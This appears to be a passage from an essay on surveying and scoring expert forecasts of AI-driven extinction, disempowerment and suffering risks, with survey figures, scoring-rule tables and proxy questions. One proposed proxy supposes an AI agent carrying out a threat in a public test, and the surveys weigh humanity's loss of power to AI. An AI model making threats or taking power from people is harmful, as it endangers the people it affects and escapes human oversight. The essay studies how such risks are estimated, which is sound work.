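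All this takes much longer than moving a slider, so CaML would probably have received far fewer than 1,444 votes. It could still have asked the 14 panellists.

### Surveys that come closer

The closest large-scale equivalent of such a questionnaire is a question that AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers several times. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording from 2016 and 2019 and codes the outcomes from +2 to −2. The figures below come from 2,704 responses in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

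| Impact | Code | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) | +2 | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | +1 | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | −2 | 5% | 9% |

This is much better than asking whether people agree with one statement, because each person gives a whole distribution and the bad outcomes are separate categories. The medians add up to only 75%, so calculations should use the means or, better, each person's own answers.

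The last row is hard to score because it covers both extinction, its example, which is worth 0 on the scale used for s-risks, and everything worse. Coding all of these outcomes as −2 can understate the worst ones. Using the means, the average impact is 0.46 + 0.29 − 0.18 − 0.18 = +0.39. If "extremely bad" counted as −10 instead, the average would be 0.46 + 0.29 − 0.18 − 0.90 = −0.33. The survey can't be used to choose between these codes, because it has no question about how bad the outcomes in that row are.

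As an invented example, suppose a tenth of the 9% were futures worth −10 and the rest were extinction, worth 0. With the baseline at 1, extinction would contribute 0.081 × 1 = 0.081 to the expected loss. The terrible futures would contribute more, 0.009 × 11 = 0.099, despite being a ninth as likely.

An earlier survey had a similar limitation. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave about a one in three chance of an outcome that is "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The comparable sum of means in 2023 is 27%, but neither figure is an estimate of s-risk.

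AI Impacts also asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in the latest survey. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About a tenth of the nearly 20,000 researchers it invited replied. In 2023 the median was 5%. Again, someone could answer 10% whether they expected the future after such a loss to be empty or full of suffering.

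Small changes in wording can change the answers a good deal. In 2023 the mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 16.2%, while the mean for all "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%. The narrower description received the higher average, though some researchers may not regard every loss of power as extremely bad, and different numbers of people answered the two questions. Portfolio reports that respondents in the latest survey gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. They gave an even chance of machines being able to automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years later, although the two events sound almost alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of people who are optimistic about their field.

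The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the danger, but the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023.

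That audience also chose from ranges instead of writing down a number. Wide ranges are a poor choice for s-risks. If the lowest range ran from 0% to 20%, answers of 1% and 10% would look identical, though 10% implies ten times the expected loss.

Written descriptions of each point on a scale help people interpret it more consistently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 participants in several rounds to refine expert judgment, a method called a Delphi study. It described each level of severity in detail, covering physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and intangible harms such as effects on rights and democracy. An s-risk survey could similarly describe each band by the number of victims and how intensely and how long they suffer.

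Clear wording won't remove all disagreement, even when anyone can check the outcome. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Organisers also need to publish the exact question beside the answers. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Institute's expert panel, said in its summary that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter who looked up the underlying question argued that the summary had seriously misreported it.

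None of these surveys covers the moral status of the minds involved. CaML pointed to Lucius Caviola's work on digital minds as an example of the more rigorous research it would like to see. Forecasts about whether digital minds will exist and be able to suffer would help estimate the probability of many s-risk scenarios, but that estimate also requires the chance that anyone makes them suffer.

### How to score a probability

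Scoring rules help show whose probabilities deserve trust by comparing each probability with what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. Lower is better for both. Both are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

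Take two forecasters, one who gives an event a 1% chance and another who gives it 10%.

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.9801 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | 4.61 | 2.30 |

A forecaster who says 1% scores slightly better than one who says 10% when the event doesn't happen, but much worse when it does. A single event cancels the advantage from about 17 non-events under the Brier score and about 24 under the logarithmic score.

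The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose the true chance is 5%. The expected Brier scores are 0.0491 for the 1% forecast and 0.0500 for the 10% forecast, so the 1% forecast is slightly better. The expected logarithmic scores are 0.240 and 0.215, so the 10% forecast is better. The Brier score depends on the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the true chance, and 1% is nearer to 5% than 10% is. The logarithmic score depends more on ratios, and 5% is five times 1% but only half of 10%.

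Ratios matter more for s-risks, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Someone who reports 0.1% when the probability is 1% understates the expected loss by nine tenths. If the event happens, that error worsens their Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but it worsens their logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens, which discourages people from rounding small risks down to zero.

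It takes many cases to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. If 20 independent events each had a 10% chance, there would still be a 12% chance that none of them happened. With 100 events, that chance would be about one in 38,000, compared with 37% if each event had a 1% chance. Insurers and weather forecasters have that many cases, but humanity will have only one long-run future, so we can't check estimates about it this way.

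### Why distant outcomes have no score

A forecast about the far future can't be scored while the forecaster is alive to learn from the score, and in some outcomes nobody would be left to score it. If a survey asks about both a multipolar and a unipolar world, at most one of them will exist at the chosen date, so at least one of the forecasts can never be checked. Even an observer in the distant future couldn't simply look up the result, because it depends on which minds can feel and on the exchange ratio.

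One way around this is to use proxies, which are events with some connection to the outcome that will either happen or not within a few years. For s-risks from rivalry, we could ask people whether the leading developers will be less than three months apart in 2030, or whether an AI agent will carry out a threat in a realistic public test.

A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows how quickly a proxy can produce feedback. It asked for the longest task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open,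 METR, which measures these times, added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already exceeding the public's forecast for the end of the year.

A good record on such questions is a reason to trust someone's judgment about the speed of AI progress, and perhaps about AI in general. It is only weak evidence that they understand how rivalry leads to suffering, because any link between the proxy and that outcome is a guess.

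Suppose a forecaster gives an s-risk a 5% chance. She thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI agent will carry out a threat in a public test by 2030 if the world is heading for an s-risk, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her forecast for the test is then 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 21%. If the agent carries out the threat, she should raise her estimate of the s-risk to 0.02/0.21, or about 9.5%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 3.8%. Organisers can score the 21% forecast in 2030. But another forecaster, who gives an s-risk only a 1% chance, could also arrive at 21% by using 40% and about 20.8% for the two conditional estimates. Both would get the same score on the test, even though their estimates of the s-risk differ by a factor of five.

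### Predicting other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's judgment. The organisers form two groups and ask the members of each to predict the other group's median forecast, and whoever comes closest gets the best score. People who expect the other group to think hard and follow the evidence have a reason to do the same, because careful reasoning is their best guide to what that group will conclude. The organisers can work out the scores within days, even for a question about the year 3000.

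CaML could have tried this with almost no extra work, since its panel voted before the community did. It could have asked forum users to predict the panel's lean on s-risk work as well as cast their own votes. Their predictions would have shown whether they knew how far their views were from the panel's, but not which group was right.

The method rewards agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong. A forecaster might believe the chance of an s-risk is 10% but expect the other group's median to be 2%. She would score best by answering 2%, and the results would omit her reasons for believing 10% unless the organisers also asked for her own estimate and let her explain it. Two groups from the s-risk field might accurately predict each other's high estimates, and two groups of sceptics could likewise match on low ones. Mixing both kinds of people in each group would avoid this, but a mistake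 they all shared would still not lower their scores.
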